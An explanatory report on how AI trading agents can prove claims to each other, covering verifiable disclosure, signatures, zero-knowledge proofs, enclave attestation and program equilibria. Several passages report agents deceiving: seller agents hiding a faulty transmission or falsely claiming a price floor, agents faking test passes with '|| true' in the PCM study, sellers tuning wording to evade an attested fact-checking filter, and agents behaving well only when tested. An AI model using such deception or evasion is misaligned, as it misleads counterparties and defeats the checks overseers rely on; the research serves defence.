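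Selection also works when a seller can prove a range instead of an exact figure. Suppose a jacket's price is fixed at $60 and the buyer can only take it or leave it. If sellers proved their exact quality, the buyer would accept only jackets worth $60 or more, which is 40% of them. Suppose instead that every seller above 20 proves only that its jacket is "at least 20". These jackets are worth $60 on average, so the buyer is just willing to buy, and 80% of sellers make a sale. The best sellers have no reason to prove more, because the price cannot rise. Buyers gain nothing on average, whereas with exact proof they would get jackets worth $80 on average for $60.

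Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, prove a general version of this. When the receiver has only two options and the facts are finely graded, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as if it could commit in advance to any policy for releasing information, so banning false messages does not make the sender worse off.

When the fact in question is yes-or-no, someone limited to verifiable statements has much less ability to sway the decision. In one example, 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who could commit in advance to a suitably biased investigation would get convictions in 60% of cases. One who already knows the truth and can make only verifiable statements gets only the guilty 30% convicted.

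Buyers can also defend themselves by treating "at least 20" as exactly 20. Sellers above 60 then have to prove that they are above 60, which reveals the hidden differences. Titova and Zhang show that this fully revealing outcome is also an equilibrium, so the result depends partly on how buyers interpret vague evidence.

### Do AI agents fit the argument better than people?

AI agents should be better than people at reading evidence. A person may look at three test reports, while a buyer agent can read all 50, which leaves the seller less room to choose what the buyer sees. Cryptographic tools may also make claims easier to prove. But a seller agent might run hundreds of cheap tests and present only the best few. Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had drawn, but a buyer agent may not know how many tests a seller ran. A certificate would be more useful if it also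 proved that the seller had run no other tests.

An operator can instruct its buyer agent to assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, so the agent doesn't have to learn this from experience. It is less clear whether agents do this without instructions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey court. The larger models revised their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, and smaller models followed it less closely. But the models eventually saw all the evidence, so the study didn't test how they interpret omissions. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on persuasion games with known solutions, and only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the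 theory for the researchers to use them. Newer models probably do better.

AI agents can also be sceptical of the wrong things. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knew which room was deadly and three others did not. Most models often expressed doubt about the informed agent's honest warnings, including Claude Opus 5 in 84% of cases. Agents that voiced doubt entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. These warnings came without proof. Unravelling needs agents that doubt silence but accept proof, and a general tendency to distrust others helps only with doubting silence.

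On the seller's side, language models now give away less of what they know. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that models playing a hidden-identity game revealed so much that they usually lost, but the sellers in the more recent used-car negotiations did not mention the faulty transmission.

### Disclosure among language-model traders

The same logic applies beyond product quality to anything the other side wants to know, including the most a buyer would pay. If buyer agents could prove their spending limits, those with the lowest limits would do so to get a better price. Sellers would then expect a higher limit from any buyer that stayed silent, so the buyers with the next-lowest limits would disclose too, and so on until only those with the highest limits stayed silent. Operators might end up revealing figures that they all wanted to keep private.

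In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when traders have this kind of information. They ran ten language models through three types of market, mostly with copies of the same model trading with each other. The researchers, not the agents, decided what to disclose, and everything they disclosed was true. With the least disclosure, agents knew only their own values or costs. Coarse disclosure added a hint, such as which goods the other side preferred, and full disclosure gave exact figures.

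In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure led to smaller gains from trade than coarse disclosure. Each agent submitted one price, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price. With exact figures disclosed, sellers on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on nearly every model bid further below what the good was worth to them. Many worthwhile trades therefore failed. Moving from coarse to full disclosure cut Claude Opus 5.5 agents' gains from 95% to 64% of the maximum, and Grok 4.7 agents' gains from 97% to 62%. Claude Sonnet 5 agents lost less than two percentage points. When the researchers paired different models, all six combinations did better with coarse disclosure.

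Results were more mixed when two agents swapped goods. Sharing exact values instead of only rankings lowered the total gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86%. The stronger traders could find good swaps from the rankings alone, and they used the exact values to push for a larger share. With ten types of goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings.

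When agents haggled over a single item, disclosing exact figures could lead to more deals but less equal ones. In negotiations of up to six messages, Grok 4.7 agents agreed 80% of the time under coarse disclosure and every time under full disclosure. But under full disclosure, whichever side made the first offer took most of the gain. Sellers got 99% of it when they went first and 17% when they went second. At the same length, seven of the ten models did better overall with full disclosure, as measured by a score that rewards both reaching a deal and splitting the gain evenly.

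These experiments leave open whether agents would choose to disclose, and they involve no uncertainty about quality. But they show that true information can reduce the total gains from trade when it reveals how far the other side can be pushed. The effect also depends on who receives the information. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the traders' combined gains, and let each trader accept or reject its proposal. The mediator came close to the maximum, although agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse disclosure. In the haggling experiment, coarse disclosure meant telling both agents only whether any price would benefit them both. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle establish this without revealing either side's limit.

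## What can signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs establish about a claim?

A seller agent may want to prove a fact to its counterpart without revealing the figures behind it. Cryptography offers four tools for this, each of which establishes only a narrow kind of claim.

### What each tool proves

A digital signature shows who vouched for a message. The signer computes it from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual standard of security, which is that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. If the signature on a jacket's test certificate checks out, the holder of the laboratory's key signed exactly that text, but the text may still be false. A seller agent can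 also sign "fully waterproof" with its own key when the jacket is not. It cannot later deny having made the claim, which makes a refund or fine easier to enforce.

A hash commitment shows that its author had settled on a value by a certain time. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. To commit to a price, a seller hashes it together with a long random number and sends the buyer the result. The seller later reveals the price and the random number, and the buyer hashes them to check that the result matches. The commitment hides the price until then and stops the seller from changing it. Without the random number, the buyer could hash every price from one cent to $1,000 in a fraction of a second and look for a match.

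An append-only log shows that a record exists and that nobody has altered or removed it since it was logged. The log's operator hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, the root of the tree. Any change to an old record changes the root, which the operator signs. Proving that a record is in the log takes one hash per level of the tree, or 20 hashes for a million records. An operator might still show different people different versions, so some logs have outside witnesses who sign a new root only if it is consistent with those they saw before. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) has both agents sign the records of their dealings, so that neither can rewrite what it offered. But a log cannot show that its operator recorded everything that happened.

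A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a hidden value meets a condition, without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier if the value meets the condition, and a dishonest prover has practically no chance of doing so if it doesn't.

### Proving a cost without revealing it

The bread seller in the earlier price negotiations falsely told its buyer that it could not go below $2.30. Suppose buyers have stopped believing such claims. A seller whose bread costs it $1.32 a loaf gets an offer of $1.20 and wants to prove that the offer is below its cost without revealing the cost.

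Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for the reverse problem, in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit. It uses a Pedersen commitment, which allows arithmetic on the hidden value. The commitment is built from two public points on an elliptic curve, G and H. Anyone can add points or multiply them by whole numbers, but cannot feasibly recover the multiplier from the product.

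1. Before bargaining starts, the seller picks a random number r and sends the buyer C = 132G + rH. The buyer learns nothing from C, because every possible cost would give the same C for some value of r.
2. The buyer offers $1.20. In whole cents, the seller must now show that its cost is at least 121, so that the cost minus 121 is zero or more.
3. The buyer computes D = C − 121G for itself. D equals 11G + rH, which is a commitment to the difference, but the buyer doesn't know that the difference is 11.
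4. The seller proves that the number inside D lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. The simplest way is to write 11 in binary, commit to each of 32 digits separately, and prove that each one is 0 or 1. The buyer checks that the digit commitments, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to D.

The seller must still prove that a digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Call the digit's commitment B. If the digit is 0, then B = sH, where s is a random number the seller chose, so the seller only has to show that it knows s. It sends A = wH for another random number w, receives a random challenge e, and replies with z = w + es. The buyer checks that zH = A + eB. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same A could calculate s from the answers, so a seller that doesn't know s can prepare for only one challenge and will almost certainly get another. If the digit is 1, the same proof works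 for B − G. A standard construction joins the two proofs so the buyer can tell that one is genuine but not which. In practice, the seller computes e by hashing the exchange so far, including a fresh random number from the buyer's side, so it can send the whole proof in a single message.

A dishonest seller has several ways to attack this, and most of them fail:

- It claims that its cost is above $2.30. The difference is now 132 − 231 = −99. Arithmetic on these commitments wraps around at a number of about 250 binary digits, so −99 becomes an enormous number that does not fit into 32 digits.
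- It puts a 2 where a binary digit should be. Gopalakrishna made 2,000 random attempts to forge a proof for such a digit, and the verifier accepted none.
- It insists that C contained 250 all along. To show this, it would have to find a new r that gives the same C, which would mean working out how G and H are related.
- It reuses a proof from another sale. The hash that produced the challenge covers the fresh random number, the order and both agents' identities, so the old proof doesn't verify.

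The seller can still cheat by committing to a false cost at the start. If it sends C = 250G + rH, the difference from 231 is 19, every digit is valid and every check passes. Committing early only stops the seller from changing its claimed cost in response to the buyer's bids. The proof is about the committed value, and nothing connects that value to the seller's accounts. Gopalakrishna calls this the problem of source integrity.

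The remedy is to have someone else supply the figure. The bakery's supplier could sign a commitment to the invoice price, and the seller would then prove its statement about that commitment. The buyer would still have to trust the supplier, who might issue an inflated invoice and refund the difference later.

### Matching claims to records

Agents also make claims about what they have done. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120, saying that a manager approved it and the refund software passed its tests. In Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a separate service called the signer records the agent's actions in an append-only log that the agent cannot write to. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message. The receiver marks a claim proven if a record written by someone other than the agent shows exactly what the claim states. It marks the claim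 unproven if there is no evidence, the only evidence is the agent's own report, or the match is uncertain. A claim fails if its form is invalid, its evidence doesn't pass verification, or the records don't support it.

Signing the records was the easy part. Ghosh found several ways in which a genuine record could support a false claim:

- Agents name their own actions. One could give the name "refund-81-approved" to an action that only reads a file, get a person to approve it, and cite the approval. In an early version, a receiver could also accept the approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. PCM can now compare the approved action and its details with the request.
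- A command can report success even when the tests fail. Adding "|| true" to the usual test command has this effect. PCM accepts only plain commands that begin with one of 42 listed test programs, but some of these can still be set to run no tests at all.
- Two programs may read one address differently. A Mac treated 0127.0.0.1 as 127.0.0.1 while the verifier read it as 87.0.0.1, so an agent could prove contact with a machine it had never reached. PCM now leaves such claims unproven.
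- A record of trying to connect to a website does not show that the connection succeeded. Conversely, honest agents that reached a site and got a "not found" error could not prove it, because the log recorded only that the request had failed.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, all of which relied on stale evidence, such as a test that passed until someone changed the code. Among 83 honest messages, the receiver rejected 2 and marked 12 as unproven.

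The detection rate therefore depends on what a receiver does with unproven claims. A receiver that refuses to act on them catches 98.6% of these lies but turns away 17% of honest messages, although the 12 senders could fix the problem by making a more complete claim. A receiver that acts on them catches 88% of the lies and turns away 2.4% of honest messages. Neither detection rate would hold against a liar that knows the protocol, because it could send stale evidence every time. Ghosh had also repaired the protocol after it accepted 23 of 687 lies in a first run, and most of the messages in the second run were the same.

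The rules that match claims to records seem to matter more than the cryptography. Ghosh modelled what receivers could check under several existing protocols. A signed identity card for the sender stopped none of the 712 lies, because the sender was the one lying. Receipts from a public log let 550 through, signed payment authorisations let 504 through, and both combined with signed web requests let 365 through.

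PCM has two weaknesses that matter in a market. First, the receiver must trust whoever runs the signer. A seller's operator gains from the seller's lies, so a buyer would want a marketplace or another outsider to run the signer instead. Second, the sender chooses which records to show. Ghosh has designed, but not yet added, a rule that makes the sender include every record since the one it cites. If a seller had to run every product test through the log, a similar rule covering all of those tests would expose a seller that ran hundreds and showed only the best.

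### Different checks for different claims

PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), named after a term in classical Indian philosophy for a means of valid knowledge, covers a wider range by sorting claims by their grounds. Each type has its own check, which returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

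| Type of claim | Example from a jacket listing | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The fabric withstood a 10-metre column of water" | Fetch the test record and compare the figure |
| Citation | "The laboratory's report calls the seams sealed" | Fetch the report and look for the quoted words |
| Inference | "It will therefore keep you dry in heavy rain" | Repeat the reasoning from its premises |
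| Analogy | "It performs like the leading brand's jacket" | Recalculate the similarity |

Checks on measurements and citations give the same answer every time. Checks on inferences and analogies may need a language model as judge, which might give a different verdict on a second run. Kadaboina handles this by recording the judge's inputs and output so that an auditor can compare the two runs. The format also has a loophole for analogies. If the seller doesn't state how similar the two jackets are, the claim counts as verified whenever the similarity calculation runs, whatever its result.

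A "verified" measurement matches its source, but the source may be wrong. Kadaboina states that the protocol does not prevent an attacker from publishing invented content on a site it controls and citing that content accurately.

### Certificates that an action follows a policy

An operator may care more about whether an action obeys agreed rules than about what its counterpart says. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to the action a proof that it obeys the rules. The method turns a rule into an arithmetic expression that equals zero if the rule is satisfied and is positive if it is broken. The condition that two numbers are equal becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

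Suppose a purchasing agent must pay the quoted price q unless a manager has approved another price. Let p be the price paid, and let m be 1 if the manager approved and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes:

(p − q)² × (m − 1)² = 0

If the agent pays $62 on a quote of $60 without approval, the left side is 4 × 1 = 4 and the action breaks the rule. With approval, the left side is 4 × 0 = 0 and the action complies. To also require delivery to a registered address, the operator would write the delivery address and the registered address as numbers and add the square of their difference to the left side. The agent then proves that the total is zero, and it can keep some of the values hidden.

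The certificate establishes only that suitable hidden values exist. If m is one of them and nothing else constrains it, the agent can set it to 1, so a useful rule would have to require the manager's signature. Gabbay also warns that a certificate does not show that the policy is sensible or that the software translating it into arithmetic is free of bugs. Measuring the resources needed to produce such certificates remains future work.

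### What proof costs

The resources a proof needs depend mostly on how much computation it covers. Proving something about one number is quick. *VET Your Agent* (2025) measured a web proof, in which a notary helps show that a particular website or model service sent a particular response. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved an entire run of a coding assistant. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step by which models with about 32 billion parameters processed 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

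| What the proof or check covers | Time to produce | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's certificate, using signatures and hashes | – | 0.1 ms | Zhou |
| A message with logged evidence | About 1 s, waiting for the log | About 1 ms | Ghosh |
| A hidden 32-bit number lies in a range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | Gopalakrishna |
| A response came from a given service | 2.93 s, against 0.90 s without proof | – | *VET Your Agent* |
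| A coding assistant's whole run | 99.7 s | 0.28 s | Wang and colleagues |
| 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5–121.8 s | 19–56 s | Solberg |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proving a model's computation is much harder than running it. The prover must account for every intermediate value and use exact arithmetic, which AI chips are not built for. Checking the proof is easier because of a method called sumcheck. To verify a claimed sum of a billion terms, the verifier sends about 30 random challenges, each of which halves the problem, while the prover has to work through all the terms.

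These proofs are quickly becoming faster to produce. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs about 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg's prover, Sable, is 40 to 64 times faster on the same work. It is still 41 to 50 times slower than running the model, but a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor. Unlike Sable, FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret, but it normally checks only one generated token, whereas Sable checks the whole reply.

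Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on one model, this version chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time, so a company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by keeping the original model and proving a random sample of its steps. With the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation in every reply without being sure of getting caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

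Faster methods rely on less secure assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needs 388 seconds, but the check replaces cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how models' internal values differ. Hardware attestation is also fast, but buyers must trust the chip's maker.

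In most sales, a proof about a number that a laboratory has signed is more useful to the buyer than a proof of the model's computation. A proof of the computation would show that a certain model wrote "fully waterproof", but not whether the jacket leaks. The proof about the signed number takes a few milliseconds of computing, so the cost of proof, c, is mainly the price of the laboratory's test, and that price determines which sellers stay silent.

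### Where trustworthy inputs come from

These methods can let a reader trust a claim as much as its source, but none of them makes the source truthful. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* with a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can guarantee that the report came from the chosen website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a source's trustworthiness is often good evidence that its data are correct. A commercial claim is therefore worth proving cryptographically if someone other than the seller recorded the fact and has little to gain from falsifying it.

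| Claim | Who could sign the record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have paid" | The bank or payment network | Whether the payer will dispute the payment |
| "We made this offer on Tuesday" | A timestamping service or log operator | Whether the offer was sincere |
| "The fabric passed a waterproofing test" | The laboratory | The seams, other jackets and any failed tests |
| "Our last 50 orders arrived on time" | The carrier | Orders sent some other way, and the next order |
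| "This jacket is well made" | Nobody, except for the parts someone can measure | Most of the claim |
| "We won't accept less than $2.30" | Nobody | The whole claim |

Payments and timestamps are the easiest cases because the record largely is the fact. When a bank's ledger shows that money has moved, there is little else to check. A test result is less direct evidence of what the buyer will get, because the laboratory examined a different sample. No single source can confirm quality in the everyday sense. A seller can break quality into properties that a laboratory can measure, but it will tend to choose the ones on which its product does well.

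No one else can sign a record of what an agent intends. An agent can commit to a written plan before it makes an announcement, and opening the commitment later would show whether the plan matched the announcement. But the agent could just as easily write a false plan, or change its mind. Even if the bread seller honestly proves that its cost is above $1.20, that doesn't show it would refuse $1.20, because it may prefer a small loss to being left with stale bread.

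Signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs cannot verify some of the claims that are most profitable to lie about, which concern quality, delivery times and past performance. The junior developer in the Bidding Arena, who needed 21 days for a 14-day job, could use signed records to prove when earlier projects finished. If those projects were all late, a client might correctly infer this from the developer's failure to share the records, but no signature or proof could verify the promise to finish this job in 14 days.

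## Can an agent prove what program it runs and how it will behave?

The client in the Bidding Arena could not verify a promise to finish in 14 days, but it could judge the promise better if it knew how the developer's agent decides what to promise. To learn this, it would need to know which program the agent runs and how that program tends to behave. Hardware can identify a program fairly reliably, but predicting the program's behaviour is much harder, especially if most of it is a language model.

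### How hardware vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

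1. The enclave loads the program and records its hash, called the measurement. Changing the program changes the measurement.
2. The program runs on a user's request and produces a reply. It may also use secret data, such as the operator's private instructions.
3. The program hashes the request and the reply together.
4. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the operator cannot reach. A certificate links the key to the company behind the hardware, such as Amazon or Intel.
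5. The reader checks the signature, hashes the published code and compares the result with the measurement. It also hashes the request and the reply it received, and checks that they match the document.

The reader can rely on step 3 because the published code shows that the program hashes the real request and reply, and a program that hashed a false reply would have a different measurement. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) also has the reader send a fresh random number for the hardware to sign, so that an operator cannot reuse an old attestation. All these guarantees depend on hardware whose protections researchers have broken before, as *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) notes.

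### An attested safety filter

An operator may advertise a safety filter, or guardrail, and then skip it or run a weaker one. Users can't check, because operators keep the agent's instructions private. Jin and colleagues put a public filter inside a small wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The enclave measures the wrapper and the filter, and only then loads the agent as secret data, so users can verify the filter without seeing the agent.

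Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's servers. They simulated cheating by altering a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification detected the tampering in all 210 trials.

Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5. Running inside the enclave caused more delay, because traffic had to pass through encryption and network proxies.

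| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply, content test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply, fact-check test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, roughly 18 times as much. This adds only 18 cents an hour. An agent that made ten sales an hour would pay less than 2 cents extra for each, so the cost of proof, c, would be small for most goods.

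The attestation proves that the filter ran, but the filter may work badly. Llama Guard 3, the content filter in the tests, caught 54% of unsafe messages, and only 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety.

They also tested Loki, a tool that looks up an agent's factual claims on the web, which is closer to what a buyer needs. Loki caught 81% of false answers but wrongly flagged 39% of true ones. In the earlier payoff example with G = 10, L = 40 and c = 1, that false alarm rate would raise the detection rate at which honesty becomes the better choice to 0.53. Loki's detection rate would exceed this if sellers did nothing to evade the tool.

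But a seller can easily try to evade the filter. Users need the filter's code to check its hash, so a seller can get it too and test different wordings on its own copy until one passes. If each wording of a lie had an independent 19% chance of getting past Loki, a seller that tried 11 would find one that worked about 90% of the time. The detection rate would then be about 0.10. Honest sellers could remove nearly all their false alarms in the same way, but the threshold would still be 0.22, so lying would be profitable. This calculation probably exaggerates how easy evasion is, since different wordings of one false claim would tend to fail together. On the other hand, Loki might find nothing on the web about a jacket's seams except what the seller had published.

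Jin and colleagues point out two other gaps. The measurement does not cover the agent, so if the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the filter. They suggest limiting the secret part to text instructions. Their agent also called language models on other companies' servers, including the one used as the content filter, so users would have to trust those companies as well as Amazon.

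### What a program's hash leaves open

A seller may not want to publish the code that decides its offers, because rivals could copy it and buyers could search it for weaknesses. If the code is secret, a buyer learns little from its hash. The buyer can tell whether today's program is the one it dealt with last week, so a good record can attach to a particular program as well as to a name. An auditor who has read the code in private could also vouch for the hash. Without such a record or audit, the buyer does not know what the program does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, likewise stresses that an attestation is only as useful as the reader's ability to interpret it.

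Publishing everything would not fully solve the problem, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so knowing what an agent is does not make its behaviour certain. An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour without changing the model, by hiding instructions in something the agent reads.

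Agents also rely on tools, databases and other agents that may be outside the enclave. If a seller agent delegates delivery to another company's agent, an attestation of the seller agent doesn't cover the delivery. Forough and colleagues list attesting whole chains of agents as an open problem.

### A shared model that neither side controls

The two sides could keep their secrets from each other by submitting them to a model that neither controls. In Duddu and He's trusted model environment, the parties send encrypted data to an agreed model inside an enclave, and the model answers questions about the data. A jacket seller could submit its full product record and let the buyer ask whether the seams leak, so the seller's agent would no longer choose which parts of the record the buyer hears about.

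The enclave issues a separate attestation for each part of the process. One identifies the model by the hash of its weights, and another identifies the private input by its hash, without revealing the content. A third ties the answer to that model, that input and the instructions the model received. A second model, the monitor, reads the answer before release, and the enclave attests to the monitor's verdict too.

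The monitor checks for leaks of private data, not for lies. In Duddu and He's question-answering tests, undefended models repeated private details word for word in 57% to 100% of their answers to hostile questions, depending on the model. Extra training against leaks, combined with the monitor and a step that rewrites any answer it flags, cut that rate to about 1%. These figures cover only details that a separate tool had identified as private, so the true leakage could be higher.

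Attestation added about 0.1% to the running time, but the monitor added 8.6 seconds to answers that took 2 or 3 seconds to produce. Rewriting a flagged answer took another 29 seconds.

A different monitor could compare a seller's listing with its product record. The buyer would then know that a particular model had found no contradiction between the listing and a particular record, but not how often that model makes mistakes. The seller might also have submitted a false record, so a laboratory or another outsider would have to sign the record, as with cryptographic proofs.

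Enclaves can also let an agent inspect something and then forget it. A buyer often can't judge information without seeing it, but has little reason to pay for it afterward. Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer's agent inspect the information inside an enclave that deletes what the agent learned if there is no sale. A seller could use the same method to let a buyer's agent examine the seller's code without giving the code away.

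### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose a buyer and a seller can each read and understand the other's program. They make a single sale, in which the buyer pays and the seller ships at the same time. Each can deal honestly or cheat. The buyer cheats by cancelling the payment later, and the seller cheats by sending a leaky jacket. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer deals honestly | Buyer cheats |
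|---|---|---|
| Seller deals honestly | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Seller cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each side gains 1 by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get nothing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two will never meet again, neither has any reason to believe the other's promise to be honest.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. He defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, deal honestly; otherwise, cheat." Both deal honestly and get 2. A player that submits anything else is cheated and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*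 (2022), the idea goes back to a 1984 paper.

A promise is no longer cheap talk when the other side can read the program that will carry it out. Nobody could sign a record showing that the bread seller would refuse less than $2.30, but a buyer could read a line of code that rejects every lower offer. The code would make the refusal credible, but the seller's story about its costs would still be false, because its actual cost would still be $1.32.

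Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space in either program would make two honest traders cheat each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other side will be honest with them. One such program is honest if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because it is honest only when it has proved that the other program will be honest in return.

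When this program meets a copy of itself, the outcome is less obvious, because each copy needs a proof about the other. Let P be the statement "this program deals honestly with its copy". If P has a proof, the program will find it and deal honestly, which makes P true. The logical system that the program uses can itself prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both copies find it and deal honestly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends this reasoning to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

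A program can also simulate the other program instead of proving anything about it. If both programs always did this, they would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by dealing honestly a small share of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its choice. If that share is 5%, a chain of simulations between two copies of the program ends after 20 steps on average. The last copy in the chain always deals honestly, and each earlier one copies that choice. But the program also deals honestly with a cheat 5% of the time.

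Simulation works even if the other program is hard to interpret, so it is more promising than proof for neural networks. But it needs a working copy of the other agent, and it becomes unmanageable in larger groups. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, instead write each agent's strategy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the other agents' code and revises its own agent's code in response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. But the agents' goals largely aligned, so the code's author had little reason to hide deceptive behavior in it.

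### Disclosing only if the other side does

Readable programs could also help agents share private figures. In the earlier rice example, the seller's reservation price was $1 and the buyer's was $2. If one reveals its figure first, the other can push the price to that limit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program meets a condition. For example, the seller's program might reveal its figure only if the buyer's program will reveal its own and accept the midpoint. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions and without a mediator, such commitments can produce an efficient outcome, in which neither side could do better without making the other worse off. They also show how to write programs that come close to this, so that neither side could gain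 more than a small amount by switching to another program.

The disclosed figures must also be true. If the seller's program reports whatever its operator typed in, an honest buyer reveals its real limit in exchange for an invented cost. A supplier's signed invoice could support the seller's figure, but few buyers could get anyone to sign a statement of the most they would pay. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds the practical objection that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their source code.

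An agent can also choose which parts of its program to reveal. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) analyses a cautious player that judges each move by the worst result it could bring. In one example, the opponent truthfully reveals how it would respond to a certain move. This rules out that move's worst result, so the cautious player makes the move, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. The cautious player is not necessarily worse off, but the opponent will prefer to reveal truths that benefit itself.

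### Why readable code may not be enough

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses whether advanced AI systems could make credible promises. The researcher expects these systems to resemble today's neural networks, which are large, messy and opaque. The systems may even understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history and the systems might have little in common.

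More intelligence may not solve this. The post notes that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still can't explain most of its behaviour. A reader replied that the comparison may be unfair, because researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. An agent with a copy of another agent's weights could run that copy. Another reader suggested testing the copy in invented situations, such as one where it could betray its partner.

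This kind of testing works only if the copy can't tell a test from a real sale. An agent that recognises tests can pass every one and then cheat in the sale. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when players can always do this, changing what their programs do in the real exchange without changing anything the other side observes, they can sustain only the outcomes that were already stable in the original game. In the jacket sale, that means both sides cheat.

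According to the post, agents are also likely to differ in competence. A seller agent that knows far more about textiles than the buyer agent could write a delivery rule that looks harmless but lets it ship flawed goods.

An agent may also have made arrangements before anyone inspected it. For example, a seller's program might promise a full refund for any leak and carry out that promise exactly as written, but the operator has already emptied the account that pays refunds. The buyer could understand every line of the program and still lose its money.

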